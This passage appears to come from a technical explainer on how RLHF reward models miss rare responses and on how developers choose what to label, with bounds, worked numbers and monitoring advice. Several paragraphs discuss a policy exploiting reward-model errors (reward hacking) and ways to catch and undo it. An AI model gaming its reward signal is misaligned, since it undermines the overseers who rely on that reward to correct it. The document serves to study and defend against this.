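If the original data already cover the best policy well, the second policy can simply be the base model. Otherwise, Xiong and colleagues choose a second policy that differs from the first in the directions where the reward estimate is most uncertain. They measure the uncertainty with the square root of the elliptical score, and they let the second policy move away from the first only as far as the expected information justifies. They prove that the loop then needs no initial data with good coverage. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number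 of comparisons is on the order of

d² / (γ²ε²), where γ = 1 / (2 + exp(B) + exp(−B))

Here d is the number of features, ε is the target error and B limits the size of the reward weights. With d = 100, ε = 0.1 and B = 1, the formula gives about 26 million, so the number itself is less useful than the fact that the formula includes no measure of the base model's coverage.

In the three-response example, C would be the most uncertain response, so the second policy would seek it out regardless of its current score. But the theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner can compute the exploring policy. This approach needs fewer labels, but as in Foster and colleagues' analysis, the learner still has to do the work of generating a rare response.

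Nobody has a formula for the uncertainty of a large neural network, so developers use substitutes. Xiong and colleagues list three: pairing responses from different training checkpoints (as Anthropic did for Claude), varying the temperature (as Meta did for Llama 2), and taking the best of n samples according to the reward model. None of these is likely to find C. Taking the best of eight can make a response at most eight times as common, and it favours responses that already score well. In the example, eight samples from the retrained policy would contain a higher-scoring B more than 99% of the time, so this method would almost never choose C, even when it appeared.

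Another approach changes how developers fit the reward model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of the loop that favours reward models under which some policy could do very well, provided that they also fit the labels. This tends to push scores up where there are no labels. An underrated response can then become overrated, in which case training makes it common and labellers can check it. But many bad responses will also be overrated. The approach helps only if training can sample the response, so it would change nothing for a response with a base probability of 10^−12.

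### How the loop improves its own coverage

Ordinary sampling from the current policy can still greatly reduce the number of labels needed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies Online DPO with large batches and no exploration bonus. If the first batch is informative enough, the updated policy moves closer to the target policy. Its samples then cover the target better, so the next batch is more informative, and so on.

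The batch has to exceed a threshold, M, which depends on how badly a policy in the class can cover the target's features. The theory assumes linear softmax policies and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. If R limits the size of the policy's weights and ε is the error allowed in them, the numbers of labels grow roughly as follows:

- with all labels on base-model samples: M / ε²
- with labels on each new policy's samples: the larger of R² / ε² and M × ln(R / ε)

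With M = 1,000 and R = 5, leaving out constants and other factors, the formulas give:

| Allowed error ε | Base-model samples only | Current policy's samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3,900 |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 250,000 |

The loop saves nothing when a rough answer will do, but it saves a great deal when the error must be small.

This is consistent with the lower bound for Online DPO, which concerns how long it takes to get a first informative comparison. Kim and colleagues note that both methods need on the order of M labels before they can learn, and in the worst case M grows exponentially as β shrinks. The improvement starts only once the batch contains some evidence about the target.

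Batch size therefore matters in the three-response example. Suppose C is worth 3, the reward model scores it at 0, and β is 0.1. One batch of 50,000 responses from the base model has a 99% chance of containing C. Ten rounds of 5,000 have only a 39% chance, almost all of it from the first round, because training then suppresses C. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest, based on their theory, taking more samples early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

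They also propose drawing half the samples from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that covers every feature direction. In theory, this removes the dependence on M and needs only two rounds. Computing that distribution requires the features of every possible response, which is impractical for a language model. But a developer can imitate the idea by spending part of the labelling budget on varied examples prepared in advance.

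Their experiments suggest that fresh labels help. On a general chat benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a win rate of 32.0%, adjusted for response length. Three passes over one fixed set of comparisons raised it to 41.3%, while three rounds with new samples and labels raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. On a summarisation task, five rounds of new labels also beat five passes over the first round's data, where extra passes soon stopped helping.

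These comparisons hold the amount of training equal, but the method with fresh samples got more labels because it received a new set in every round. They therefore don't isolate the benefit of sampling from a better policy. A fixed reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiments also don't test how well the loop repairs a reward model that is wrong about rare responses.

A policy's high value doesn't prove that it has good coverage. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove that, under a KL penalty with weight β, a policy covers the best policy better as its own value rises. But the constant in their bound grows like exp(2R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound allows a policy within 0.01 of the best value to have a coverage coefficient of nearly 50 million.

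### Choosing what to label

A developer can score any text with the reward model, including responses that the policy would never write. So the developer can start by collecting examples of response types that might be missing from the training data, from experts, users, other models or deliberate search. People compare these examples with ordinary responses, and the developer checks whether the reward model predicts their choices. Where it doesn't, their choices show whether it rates that type of response too high or too low. The developer then samples the base model and the current policy to estimate how often each type occurs.

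| Type of response | Reward model's error | Where to get labels |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the current policy's samples | Too high or too low | Current policy |
| Rare, but present in training rollouts | Too high | Current policy, with short rounds |
| Rare | Too low | Base-model samples or prepared examples |
| Too rare to sample | Too high | Adversarial search or prepared examples |
| Too rare to sample | Too low | Outside examples, which the policy may need too |

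On-policy sampling is a good default for the first two rows. Short rounds matter for the second because the policy can exploit an error before anyone corrects it. If even brief exploitation would be harmful, the developer should prepare examples instead of waiting for the policy to produce them.

Prepared examples can greatly reduce the labelling needed for rare responses that the reward model underrates. In the example with β = 0.5, collecting 30 copies of C from the retrained policy would take about 490,000 labelled responses, whereas a developer who already had examples of C would need to label only 30 comparisons. If nobody can write such examples, the developer can generate a large unlabelled pool and use novelty-based selection to choose which responses people label. Drawing part of the pool from the base model helps, because at β = 0.1 that model produces C about 2,200 times as often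 as the retrained policy.

A reward model also learns little from comparing a response with a much weaker one, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. A response with a reward of 3 beats one with a reward of 0 about 95% of the time, and a response with a reward of 4 beats it 98% of the time, so it would take many such comparisons to tell which of the two is better. When they are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore criticise the practice of always taking the second response from the base model, and update the source of that response at intervals. A developer can still look for unusual responses in the base model's samples, but should compare them with strong responses.

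Correcting the reward model is not always enough. If C's base probability is 0.01%, a long training run will sample it and can reinforce it once its score is right. If the probability is 10^−12, the policy will still never produce C, so the developer also needs to make it likely enough to be sampled, for example by fine-tuning on a few of the outside examples or using them as hints. Correcting the score of an equally rare response that the reward model overrates can wait if the reward model will serve only this policy. The correction is needed sooner if developers plan to reuse the reward model with a stronger model, a larger search or new kinds of prompt.

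Some gaps don't need new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives more weight to existing comparisons whose responses have become more common under the current policy. This made the reward model more accurate on the policy's new responses without additional data. Reweighting can't help with a response that nobody has labelled, and a mistaken label with a large weight can do a lot of damage.

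Developers can also avoid training on prompts that the reward model's data doesn't cover. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that such prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Its training with the reward model used only prompts from that model's dataset, and left out mathematics and competitive programming, where programs give more reliable rewards. In an early experiment, keeping the mathematics prompts lowered performance on AIME 2025 by 2%.

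### What to monitor between rounds

In each round, people should label a random sample of the current policy's responses before the developer refits the reward model. The developer can then compare the reward model's predicted preferences with people's actual ones, measuring overrating and underrating separately because they can cancel out in an average. People should also label a sample of the base model's low-scoring responses, because training makes those harder to find. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly reports accuracy separately for the initial policy's responses and for responses from other sources.

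The developer should keep some of the prepared examples out of the reward model's training data. If accuracy improves on the training examples but not on these, the reward model has probably memorised particular responses and still scores that type of response wrongly. The developer should also keep testing on comparisons from earlier rounds, so that a corrected error doesn't return unnoticed.

A sudden rise in one type of response is a reason to label more of it, even if its average reward looks good. Disagreement between reward models can also help select responses to check. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among their adversarial responses (−0.70). High disagreement is therefore a better reason to ask for a label than to lower the reward automatically, especially when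 an unusual response might be good.

If the policy has already learned to exploit an error in the reward model, refitting the reward model may not correct the policy. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable option, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover. Restarting limits how far the policy can move, but it also gives a cleaner test of the repaired reward model. Before relying on that model, the developer should train several new policies with different random seeds, run at least one of them longer than planned, and have people label the results.
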